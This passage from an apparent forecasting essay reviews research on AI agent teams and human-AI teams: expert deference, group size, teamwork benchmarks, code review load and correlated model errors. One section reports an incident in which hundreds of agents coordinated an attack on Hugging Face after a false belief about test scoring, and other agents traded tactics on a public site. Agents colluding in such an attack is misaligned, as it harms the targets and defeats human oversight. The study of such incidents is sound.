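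Teams that weren't told who the expert was made errors 78.7% larger than those of the expert working alone. When the prompt named the expert, the result was about the same, with errors 81.8% larger. The agents could identify the expert but didn't defer to it. In one discussion, the expert argued against ranking a heating unit higher, because spacesuits control temperature and the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon. Another agent agreed that these points were valid, then proposed eighth place as a compromise.

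Teams whose non-experts proposed more compromises made larger errors on this task (a correlation of 0.55), and teams whose non-experts deferred more to the expert made smaller ones (−0.44). Compromise also leads to larger errors as teams get bigger. Suppose the expert places an item correctly, everyone else places it six positions too high, and the team settles on the average. The team's answer would be off by 3 places for a pair, 4.5 for a team of four and 5.25 for a team of eight. In the experiments, which compared teams of two, four and eight agents, larger teams fell further behind the expert on all three exercises.

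The same habit made the teams hard to sabotage. When the researchers told one agent to argue for the worst possible ranking, the team's result hardly suffered. The researchers suspect that training models to be agreeable encourages compromise, but they didn't compare the models with versions without this training. These exercises also used small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

A second experiment tested stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 exam-style questions from each of five benchmarks. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

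| Benchmark | Best single model | Team | Team told who has most expertise on each question | At least one member correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

The study reports losses of 6.3% to 41.1% on these benchmarks, measured against the last column, an ideal team that picks a correct member whenever it has one. The ordinary teams were only 0.5 to 2 points behind the best single model on four benchmarks, and 10.5 points behind on the fifth. Teams that knew which member had the most expertise on each question beat the best single model on four of the five. This suggests that the stronger models could defer to an expert to some extent, though the test was generous because knowing who the expert is gives a strong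 hint about the answer.

People seem to find this easier. In earlier psychological research, human teams performed as well as their expert member once they knew who it was. But the study included no human teams, and it doesn't show whether a model would defer more readily to a human expert than to another model.

### Why larger groups can do worse

Each added member brings more information but also requires more coordination, so a group could improve up to some size and then get worse. *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) found this pattern in a game where each agent sees a small piece of a hidden national flag. At each step, one randomly chosen agent tells another which country it suspects. Each agent remembers at most eight messages. With GPT-4o, the average share of agents that ended up with the right answer peaked in groups of 16 and fell in larger ones.

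Small groups of agents often agreed on the wrong answer when identifying a flag's country. Larger groups made this mistake less often, but they increasingly split between the right country and a plausible rival. In one game with the French flag, a group of four had too little evidence, a group of 16 agreed on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru, whose flag is also red and white.

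Pavlova and Tanaka explain the change with a model in which some pieces of the flag settle the matter for the agent that sees them. Most agents with such a piece keep their opinion whatever they hear, and the others copy the agents they meet. If a fraction *a* of all pieces is decisive for some country, the chance that none of *N* agents has one is

(1 − *a*)^*N*

Suppose one piece in ten points firmly to the right country and one in fifty to a rival. These invented figures show how the balance changes with size.

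| Agents | Someone has firm evidence for the right country | Someone has firm evidence for the rival | Only the right country has firm evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 8% | 32% |
| 16 | 81% | 28% | 59% |
| 64 | Over 99% | 73% | 27% |
| 128 | Over 99% | 92% | 8% |

When only the correct country has committed supporters, the rest of the group eventually adopts it, most likely in the medium-sized groups. When both countries have committed supporters, neither side can convert the other, and the undecided agents keep hearing from both.

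This explains the splits but not the whole fall in accuracy. If undecided agents copied everyone equally, the average share of agents with the right answer would keep rising as groups grew, even though more groups ended up split. To reproduce the fall, Pavlova and Tanaka had to assume that undecided agents accept one answer more readily than another.

The peak at 16 depends on the set-up and is not a general limit on team size. Changing the agents' instructions or how they communicated made a large difference. When every agent could see everyone's current guess, better instructions on how to weigh those guesses raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. Teams that combined GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.4 beat teams of either model alone, perhaps because the two make different kinds of mistakes. Pavlova and Tanaka call the game a toy model and warn against drawing conclusions from it about agents in real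 use.

In *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams*, Engelland (2026) reports that Pavlova thinks the splits probably come from the group's structure rather than from habits the models learned from people. If so, a large group of people, or of people and models, might split in the same way if its members had equally limited information and memory. The result would then be a reason to keep groups small or change how they communicate, whoever the members are.

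Other effects of group size are harder to predict. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that interaction can strengthen a bias that individual models have, create a new one or reverse a preference, and that the effect doesn't change steadily with the number of models. An earlier version, *Group size effects and collective misalignment* (2025), describes the task as a naming game, a standard way to study how groups form conventions. A test with two models may therefore be a poor guide to how hundreds will behave.

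### How newer models handle difficult teammates

The Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, which Wu and colleagues published in November 2026, tests newer models than the studies above. It has 240 tasks, 30 for each of eight aspects of teamwork, including sharing information, taking initiative, handling conflict and refusing to take unsafe shortcuts. Wu and colleagues tested 18 models, each in a team of two to five.

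A model does each task alone with all the facts, then in a team where nothing goes wrong, and then three times in a team where a teammate causes a problem. Only tasks that the model passes alone are scored, so its solo score is 100% by definition, and any lower score in a team counts as a coordination loss. Some of that loss may be chance, because a model can pass a task alone by luck and fail it on another attempt.

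| Model | Solo | With a well-behaved teammate | With a difficult teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 96.8% | 76.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 97.9% | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 95.9% | 71.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 100% | 88.1% | 59.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 64.6% | 19.1% |

These results use each model's default setting. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Argon reached 82.2%, the highest score of all. The middle column may matter more for the forecast. The leading models lost only 2 to 4 points in an ordinary team, far less than the leading models of 2025 lost in CooperBench. Progress since then may explain part of the difference, but the tasks also differ. Most of them depend on what a model does in a short conversation, and they don't require two agents to build separate pieces of software that fit together.

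The best models almost always refused unsafe shortcuts and reported misconduct. They did worst at handling conflict. In those tasks, the model and a teammate divide goods, and the aim is the highest joint total. When the leading models worked alone and could see both sides' needs, they found the best deal every time. They found it in 84% of runs with a reasonable teammate, but in only 14% when the teammate pushed for a worse deal and threatened to leave. In one camping negotiation, Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the best split, worth 39 points, then accepted one worth 37 when its teammate threatened to leave.

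The failures were smaller than one might guess from the 14%. Under pressure, the leading models still got 95% of the best possible joint points on average. But they accepted the teammate's offer in 81% of runs, although they had asked about the teammate's needs in 99%. Like the agents ranking items for the Moon, they understood the other side but gave way too easily. More reasoning made this slightly worse. Claude Opus 5.5 gave way 90% of the time at its default setting and 96% with high reasoning effort.

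Failures to take the initiative had a different cause. In one task, a supplier announces a price rise, and a colleague on leave has a large order planned for the day the new price takes effect. GPT-6 Astra found the order and placed it early. Claude Opus 5.5 read the announcement four times but protected only its own orders. In a closer study of six models, the model never noticed that action was needed in 88 of 91 failures. When models did notice, they nearly always acted. The three closed models in that study took the initiative in 92% of runs on a quiet day but 72% on a busy one.

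General ability only roughly predicts these scores. Models of nearly equal general ability differed by up to 11 points as teammates, so progress on ordinary benchmarks won't automatically produce better collaborators.

The difficult teammate is a script of fixed lines, not a person or a model. Judge models classify each message it receives, and a program uses the classification to choose the next line. Every model therefore faces the same problem, but the benchmark tests only one side of the collaboration. Predicting how two real partners would do also requires knowing how often people and models behave like the scripted teammate. For example, models that give way easily may seldom threaten to walk out on each other, in which case this weakness would hurt them little in model-only teams and more with a stubborn person. Models may also fail to notice each other's unspoken needs, in which case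 a person who states their needs would be the better partner.

### Model teams and human teams

Two studies from 2026 compared the creativity of model-only and human-only teams. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* collected 341 ideas from 114 human teams and 4,541 from model teams. Every team had three or six members. The ideas addressed six problems, ranging from plastic waste to a made-up pandemic. Five people rated the ideas without knowing where they came from, and the creativity score was novelty multiplied by usefulness.

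The model teams' ideas scored 1.50 standard deviations higher than the human ones. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with the same spread, the average model idea would beat about 93% of the human ideas. Nearly all of the difference came from novelty, where the model teams led by 1.29 standard deviations, compared with 0.08 for usefulness.

Single models already had most of this advantage over human teams. The human teams averaged 0.151. A single copy of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, averaged 0.306 at its high reasoning setting, and its best team format averaged 0.345, so the single copy had about 80% of the team's lead over people. Teamwork produced a statistically significant gain for each of the three models tested both alone and in teams, but this compares single models with the best of several team formats, which favours the teams.

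The format mattered most for GPT-4.1, the weakest of these models. It scored 0.253 alone, 0.212 in a team that didn't discuss its ideas, and 0.298 in its best team. For o3 at the high setting, the format changed the score by only 0.023. This fits the finding that stronger models gain less from working with others. Increasing team size from three to six didn't improve the ideas of people or of GPT-4.1.

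*AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 102 pairs of people with single copies of GPT-4 and two kinds of GPT-4 pair. In the first kind, one copy proposed ideas and the other criticised them. In the second kind, each copy did both. The tasks were to improve a staff cafeteria, deal with disruptive staff parties and help society save water. Trained judges rated 1,212 ideas. Both kinds of GPT-4 pair were more creative than the human pairs on every task.

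Luan and colleagues don't give a standardised difference like the 1.50 in the other study, but their test statistics imply that the type of team or single model accounted for about 29%, 20% and 39% of the variation in creativity scores on the three tasks. On saving water, the pairs did better than people, but a single GPT-4 did not. This could be a benefit of working together or of revising, because the pairs revised their idea until one of the copies gave it 10 out of 10, usually after about four exchanges, while the single model had only one attempt. A single model that criticised and revised its own idea might have improved as much.

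Wu and colleagues made a broader but less exact comparison, using six tasks based on earlier research with people. On three of them, every model tested succeeded in every run, while people had sometimes failed. In another task, groups had to combine their clues to work out who caused a car crash. Earlier research found that 93% of human groups succeeded. All the leading models did too, but only five of the seven open-weight models (those whose trained networks anyone can download) did. In a version where a teammate became upset and stopped talking, models found the right driver in only 20% of runs, and there was no human result to compare.

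In another task, a senior doctor pushes for a lumbar puncture without a recent blood test. In the original research, 79% of 1,013 nurses and doctors said they would object. They were predicting their behaviour, which may differ from what they would do on a ward, whereas the models had to respond to the pressure itself. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions, incentives and settings weren't fully matched.

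These comparisons don't settle either the output reading or the partner reading, because they lack results for mixed teams. Luan and colleagues had a few mixed pairs, but deleted their data. In those pairs, people worked with a chatbot because uneven attendance had left them without a partner.

### Large groups that organised themselves

Wu and colleagues credit teams of agents with designing new nanobodies (small proteins similar to antibodies), finding candidate treatments for diseases and proposing a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. These results are important, but without a comparison with an agent working alone, we can't tell how much the teamwork contributed.

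A large group of agents has also coordinated without anyone asking it to. In the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages and about 700 that joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Pavlova and Tanaka's summary of the investigation by METR and the research organisation Redwood Research. Earlier that year, another group of OpenAI agents had used a public website to exchange tactics.

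Hundreds of agents may be able to organise themselves even when pairs often fail at a small programming job, because the two kinds of work may make different demands. In CooperBench, one agent's mistake is enough to make the pair fail. A large group with a common aim can often succeed even if only some of its members do, and the rest can copy whatever works.

As in the Flag Game, a false belief spread through the group because no agent had access to the truth. It began with a few agents who were wrong about how their test would be scored. Some agents expressed ethical doubts about the attack, but this rarely changed what they did. A person in the group might have corrected the mistake or stopped the work, and comparing teams only by how much they achieve would leave out that benefit.

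## What limits teams of people and models

To correct the false belief behind the Hugging Face attack, a person would have had to notice it among the agents' many messages and then get the agents to drop it. Experiments with mixed teams use much smaller tasks, but people in them also have difficulty noticing when a model is wrong and getting their correction into the final result.

### Help and synergy

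In one experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time when they could see an AI system's predictions, but that was still less accurate than the system alone, which was right 73% of the time. The same researchers also asked people to classify pictures of birds. People alone were right 81% of the time, the system alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

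Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, cite both results and distinguish two kinds of success. *Augmentation* means that a person does better with the AI than without it, which happened in both tasks. *Synergy* means that the team does better than either member alone, which happened only in the bird task, where the team scored 9 points higher than its better member. The hotel team had a coordination loss, scoring 4 points lower than its better member.

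Their meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. The table gives the mixed teams' average lead in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

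| Mixed team compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

In both analyses, AI helped people, but the average team did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The intervals overlap too much to show that mixed teams have got worse. Only 171 of the newer analysis's results came from experiments that also measured the AI alone, and leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the loss to 0.20. The newer analysis covers only peer-reviewed papers, so it lags behind the latest models. AI agents did its searching and data extraction, with only small checks by people. Both analyses may overstate the loss a little, because the higher of two measured solo scores is more likely to have been raised by luck.

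In the 2024 analysis, team performance depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. On average, teams outperformed the better of the two by 0.46 standard deviations when that was the person, but fell 0.54 short when it was the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Compared with the better of the two alone, teams did 0.27 worse on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options and 0.19 better on tasks that involved creating something, though that gain could be due to chance.

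As models improve, they will outperform people at more tasks, so in the 2030s more mixed teams will be in the situation where the 2024 analysis found losses. Neither analysis included model-only teams, so neither settles the output reading. But when a mixed team does worse than its model would alone, a model-only team can outperform it even if it also does worse than a single model, as long as its loss is smaller.

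### Trusting the model too much or too little

On a yes-or-no question, a person and a model who disagree can't both be wrong. If the team keeps every answer they agree on, its lead over the model depends only on how the person handles disagreements:

team's accuracy − model's accuracy = P(person corrects the model's error) − P(person overrules the model's right answer)

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) likewise finds that synergy depends on each side's ability to correct the other's errors. Synergy gets harder to achieve as models improve. Suppose, for example, that a person is right 70% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the model.

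| Model's accuracy | Only the model is right | Only the person is right | Disagreements the person must settle correctly to beat the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21% | 21% | More than 50% |
| 90% | 27% | 7% | More than 79% |
| 95% | 28.5% | 3.5% | More than 89% |
| 99% | 29.7% | 0.7% | More than 98% |

To improve on a 99% accurate model, a person who gets 30% of the questions wrong would have to be an excellent judge of who is right when they disagree. Always accepting the model's answer would be nearly as good, and people may drift towards doing that. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found a "dominance trap", in which a large advantage for the AI discouraged people from correcting it.

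Even experts can trust a suggestion too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12of the other 40 wrong, so the effect may differ in size in a hospital. But *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors showed the same bias with a real language model.

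Other doctors seem to have gained less from a strong model than they could have. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had the model may have rejected good advice, or may never have asked the questions that would have produced it.

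Doctors may use chatbots differently in everyday practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that supported referrals to specialists. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, though the doctors may simply have paid the chatbot little attention.

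Models misplace trust too. Those that ranked equipment for the Moon failed to defer to an expert they could identify. So evidence that people rely on models badly supports the partner reading only if models rely on each other better than people rely on models.

### Reading and review

Models can produce work faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product.

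| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month. Approvals without comment roughly doubled and accounted for most of the extra load. If the number of pull requests doubled again while the number of reviewers and their habits stayed the same, only about one pull request in ten would get a written comment.

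Pull requests labelled as written by AI also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than the same developer's other changes of similar size. They didn't need more rounds of revision than the others, so the delay doesn't seem to come from poor code.

The thinner review did no obvious harm. Developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, and AI-written changes did not lead to unusually many quick fixes. Perhaps much of the earlier review had added little, or the AI reviewers replaced it well. But He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects and problems that make code harder to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending for its coding tools.

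Open-source projects show a weaker version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI research code from 224 organisations. Humans reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

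Superficial review also makes it harder to compare mixed teams with model-only teams, and the forecast depends on that comparison. A person who approves a change without reading it closely barely takes part in the work. Some teams counted as mixed may therefore already be close to model-only teams, and their results are weak evidence of what a person adds.

### Knowledge that people don't state

A programmer may know that the image library's biggest customer relies on an odd file format, and never mention it because everyone in the office knows. A model can get this information only if it detects that something is missing and prompts the programmer for it.

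*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from the company Scale AI, tests this with programming and database tasks that contain missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. Models can discover these problems only after they start work. No leading model recovered more than a fraction of the performance it had with complete information. Some models never noticed the problems, others recognised that they were unsure but still got the answer wrong, and others asked broad questions that didn't help.

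The benchmark contains no live person, as Kotalwar, Das and Rosé point out in a study of shared workspaces described below. It measures whether a model asks a question, but not whether a real colleague would understand it, know the answer or reply before the deadline. The results also date from April 2026. Training improved a fairly small model's questions and success rate, including on a type of task it wasn't trained on, so this weakness looks easier to fix than slow reading.

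A second model has less of this hidden knowledge, because most of its information about a particular job comes from files and messages that the first model can usually read too. People's unstated knowledge therefore makes them harder to communicate with, but it is also one of the main reasons to include them.

### Unclear responsibility

When several people and models share a job, each can rely on another to check it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by a person with an AI agent closed without an explicit review. About two-thirds came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing. Projects approved these contributors' changes faster and with less scrutiny than changes from core members. Few projects had guidelines for AI agents.

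*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) studied the problem under controlled conditions, but with simulated people. DeepSeek V3.2 played every team member. One copy was the AI agent, and up to two others played human colleagues, a data specialist and a researcher. The teams used tables of data to answer 38 archaeology questions, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

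| Team | Usual workspace | With shared memory and approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.71 | – |
| Agent and data specialist | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Agent and researcher | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Agent and both | 0.63 | 0.76 |

In the usual workspace, adding colleagues led to more discussion and slightly worse answers. One question was when copper first peaked. The simulated data specialist asked for broader evidence, but the agent didn't have to act on the request, and it answered with the 9th century BCE instead of the 35th.

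In the last column, the team first wrote down who knew what and who had to approve which steps. An agent could not take those steps until the named colleague agreed. For the three-member team, the written record alone raised the score to 0.69, and approvals that the researchers assigned in advance raised it to 0.64, so the combination seems to matter. The standard errors are about 0.05, so the comparison with the agent working alone is uncertain. Because one model played everyone, these were model-only teams with human job descriptions. Real colleagues might insist more firmly on a check, or forget to do it.

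Responsibility becomes harder to assign when each person brings their own agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving a whole group of users with a team of agents, one per user. The agents shared a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. These users were simulated too. In the budget scenarios, for example, each user was only an opening message explaining what their jobs were for, so no user could step in when the agents' plans clashed. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5.

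| Shared resource | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Merge queue | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, with each patient's details spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

In the budget scenarios, nobody seemed to take charge of deciding which jobs mattered most. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often placed the order before reading it. Teams kept the request in 56% to 68% of cases when the agent had read it and in 19% to 36% when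 it hadn't.

The study didn't pair agents with human partners, so it can't show whether agents collaborate better with each other than with people. It suggests that some apparent failures of collaboration come from software. When the researchers blocked the agent from ordering until it had read its messages, Opus 5 teams fixed 73% of their earlier failures, compared with 46% when they tried again without the block.

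### What people add

The simplest way for a person to contribute is to say what matters. In the merge-queue scenarios, Paliskara and colleagues gave the agents the release manager's order of priorities and had a lead agent drop the last item. The teams then reached 97% of the best possible value, more than a single agent serving everyone did. But the priorities fit in one short message sent before the work began, so model-only teams can benefit from human goals too.

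Local knowledge more often requires a person to stay involved, because its importance may become clear only halfway through a task. The psychologist Paul Meehl described a formula that predicts, from a man's habits, that he will go to the cinema this week. An observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg should overrule it. Such cases are uncommon, and a person who overrules the model too often in other cases loses the benefit, as the table of invented figures showed.

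People also bring ideas that a model would not have tried, which is why the mixed groups did best in the word search in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) credits human scientists with a practical feel for experiments that is hard to put into words, and with picking questions that are both important and solvable. King built early robot scientists and expects automation to transform research, so he has little reason to exaggerate what people can do. These are judgements about present systems, though, and he expects the machines to keep improving.

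A model doesn't automatically gain authority by becoming more capable. A manager can decide whose work takes priority, commit the company's money and take responsibility if the decision is wrong. Organisations could delegate some of these powers to models, but laws requiring human oversight may prevent them from delegating others.

### What better tools could change by 2035

Unclear responsibility is probably the easiest of these limits to remove. Software can already name an approver, block an action until that person responds and make agents read their messages before acting. HiL-Bench's training experiment suggests that models can also learn to ask about missing information, although people will still have to know the answer and be available to give it.

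Misplaced trust is harder to fix. In the 2024 meta-analysis, showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference to synergy. Dividing the work more clearly looks more promising. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in the newer experiments when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways. Training may also help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work in which doctors seemed to benefit more from a model after learning how such systems behave.

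AI tools can reduce how much reviewers have to read. Among developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used AI to understand proposed changes, but only 25% used it to decide which parts of a change deserved attention. More developers could use it this way to save time, but a reviewer who reads only the parts a model picks relies on it to pick the right ones, which can bring back the problem of trusting the model too much.

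Some human time will remain, and it matters more as models speed up. Suppose a job takes ten hours, nine for work that models can do and one for a person to read and decide. If models become *s* times faster, the mixed team needs

9/*s* + 1 hours

If a ten-hour task includes one hour of a person's work and nine hours of a model's, making the model ten times faster cuts the total to 1.9 hours, and making it a hundred times faster cuts it to about 1.1 hours. A model-only team that could also do the person's part at the same speed would need one hour in the first case and six minutes in the second. Better tools might cut the person's part to twenty minutes, but with the model a hundred times faster, the mixed team would still take about four times as long as the model-only team.

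Whether human speed counts against mixed teams depends on the deadline. If both teams have a day, a person has time to read the important parts, and the model-only team benefits from its spare hours only if it can use them to improve its work. If they have ten minutes, the person can hardly contribute. Human speed is therefore mainly a reason to expect the output reading to hold for urgent or very large jobs. It matters less for the partner reading, because a fair test gives the model the same number of turns with either partner, however long the person takes to reply.

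## How models could exchange information more effectively with each other

Two models don't have to wait for a person to read a message, and they may be able to communicate in ways that people can't. These advantages could strengthen model-only teams by 2035. But much of the evidence so far comes from small models answering exam questions, and several of the advantages have drawbacks.

### Speed and volume

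The average adult reads roughly 240 words of English a minute and speaks roughly 150. *Prefill-Free Cross-Family KV Cache Transfer for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent LLMs* (Yun, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ministral-3-14B, a fairly small model from the French company Mistral, read 32,768 tokens in 5.2 seconds. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 24,600 words. A person would need about an hour and 42 minutes to read that many, nearly 1,200 times as long as the model took.

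Models write much more slowly than they read, because they produce one token at a time. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) found in *Cache-to-Cache* that a very small model from Alibaba's Qwen family took 1.3 seconds to write an 80-token message. That is about 2,700 words a minute, or 18 times the speed of speech.

If each partner reads a 600-word message and answers with another 600 words, these rates give:

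| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the message | 2.5 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| Speaking or writing the reply | 4 minutes | 13 seconds |
| Replies in an eight-hour day | 74 | About 2,200 |

The figures for the model come from two small models, and the speed of a leading model depends on its size and hardware. Many models also reason before they answer. If the model reasoned for a minute before each reply, it would manage about 390 replies a day, still five times as many as the person.

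More messages help only if the sender includes the right facts and the receiver understands and acts on them. Suppose a receiver misreads 40% of messages at random. Sending the same content three times cuts the chance that it misreads every one to about 6%. But if one partner writes coordinates with the row first and the other reads them with the column first, as two copies of grok-3 did in the maze experiments, the receiver makes the same mistake each time, so repeating the message doesn't help.

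Yun and colleagues also tested teams of three or four small models on HiddenBench, a set of 65 group decisions in which each agent has one private fact and needs the others' facts to find the answer. On average, 11.5% of the agents chose correctly before any discussion and 29.2% did after 15 rounds of messages. Fifteen rounds should be enough to share three or four facts, so a faster channel would probably have made these teams quicker but no more accurate. The scores don't show whether the agents failed to mention their facts or failed to use what they heard. Larger models would probably do better, since the leading ones lost only 2 to 4 points with a well-behaved teammate in Wu and colleagues' tests.

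### What copies share, including their mistakes

A copy of a model can take over a job with all the context the original had if it receives the same files and conversation. Because it processes them in the same way, one agent can hand parts of a job to ten copies without briefing each one separately. A model from another company can read the same material almost as quickly but may interpret it differently.

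In principle, a model can also predict what a copy of itself will do by working out what it would do in the copy's place. The evidence for this is thin. In the small games Hayler and colleagues used, Gemini 3 Pro coordinated with its copy, but GPT-5.2 did worse once it knew its partner was a copy.

The same similarity makes a copy a poor checker of the original model's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

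Models from the same company shared more of their wrong answers, by about 2 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second. But using models from different companies removed only a small part of the overlap. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

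An example shows what this does to a second opinion. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, and the team treats agreement as confirmation. Let *e* be each model's error rate, *b* the share of questions that both get wrong, and *s* the share of those on which they choose the same wrong option. They are both right on 1 − 2*e* + *b* of the questions and agree on a wrong answer on *bs* of them, so

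P(wrong, given that they agree) = *bs* / (1 − 2*e* + *b* + *bs*)

The 33% and 60% in the table are the figures above, and the other inputs are invented.

| Second model | Both wrong (*b*) | Same wrong option (*s*) | First model's errors that the second disagrees with | Wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 4% | 33% | 93% | 2% |
| Same questions hard for both | 12% | 60% | 64% | 9% |
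| Nearly a copy | 18% | 90% | 19% | 17% |

The first model alone is wrong 20% of the time. If an independent model agrees with it, the risk of error falls to 2%, but if a near-copy agrees, the risk falls only to 17%. A person who is right only 70% of the time, but whose errors are independent of the model's, would disagree with 90% of the model's errors and 30% of its correct answers, so the team would still have to work out who was right.

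Majority voting is not collaboration as defined here, but it shows how much independent information other models can add. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If errors were independent, a vote among 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would be right about 95% of the time. But the models in the study that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

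At least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Unlike a vote, a discussion would let that model explain its reasoning, but the teams that ranked equipment for the Moon often compromised with their expert instead of deferring. Confidence is not a reliable guide to which model is right either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, although the comparison used only 46 science questions.

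Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If this continues, models in 2035 will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes will be common to different models. A person could then be more useful than a second model for catching the remaining errors, as long as they can still follow the work.

### Passing internal states instead of text

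When a language model reads text, each layer calculates two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token. Roughly, the keys help the model find relevant earlier tokens, and the values hold the information it takes from them. The model stores both in a *key-value cache* so it doesn't have to calculate them again.

Models normally communicate by writing text, which the receiver has to read to build its own cache. Several research groups have tried giving the receiver the sender's cache directly. This avoids the slow writing step, and the cache may contain details that a written message would leave out.

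*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu et al., 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system built from copies of one model. In one version, four copies act as planner, critic, refiner and solver. The planner reads the question, then reasons for up to 80 steps by feeding the output of its last layer back in as its next input instead of choosing words. The system then places the planner's cache in front of the critic's, so the critic continues as if it had done the planner's work itself. The refiner and solver receive the growing cache in the same way, and only the solver writes text.

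Zou and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why this could carry more than words. They assume that the output of one step represents *d* independent features, each of which can be positive, negative or absent, which gives 3^*d* possible states. A single token can only be one of the *V* tokens in the model's vocabulary. The number of tokens needed to distinguish all the states of one step is therefore

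*d* × log 3 / log *V*

For Qwen3-4B, with *d* = 2,560 and *V* of about 152,000, this comes to a capacity of 236 tokens per step, though a model may use little of it.

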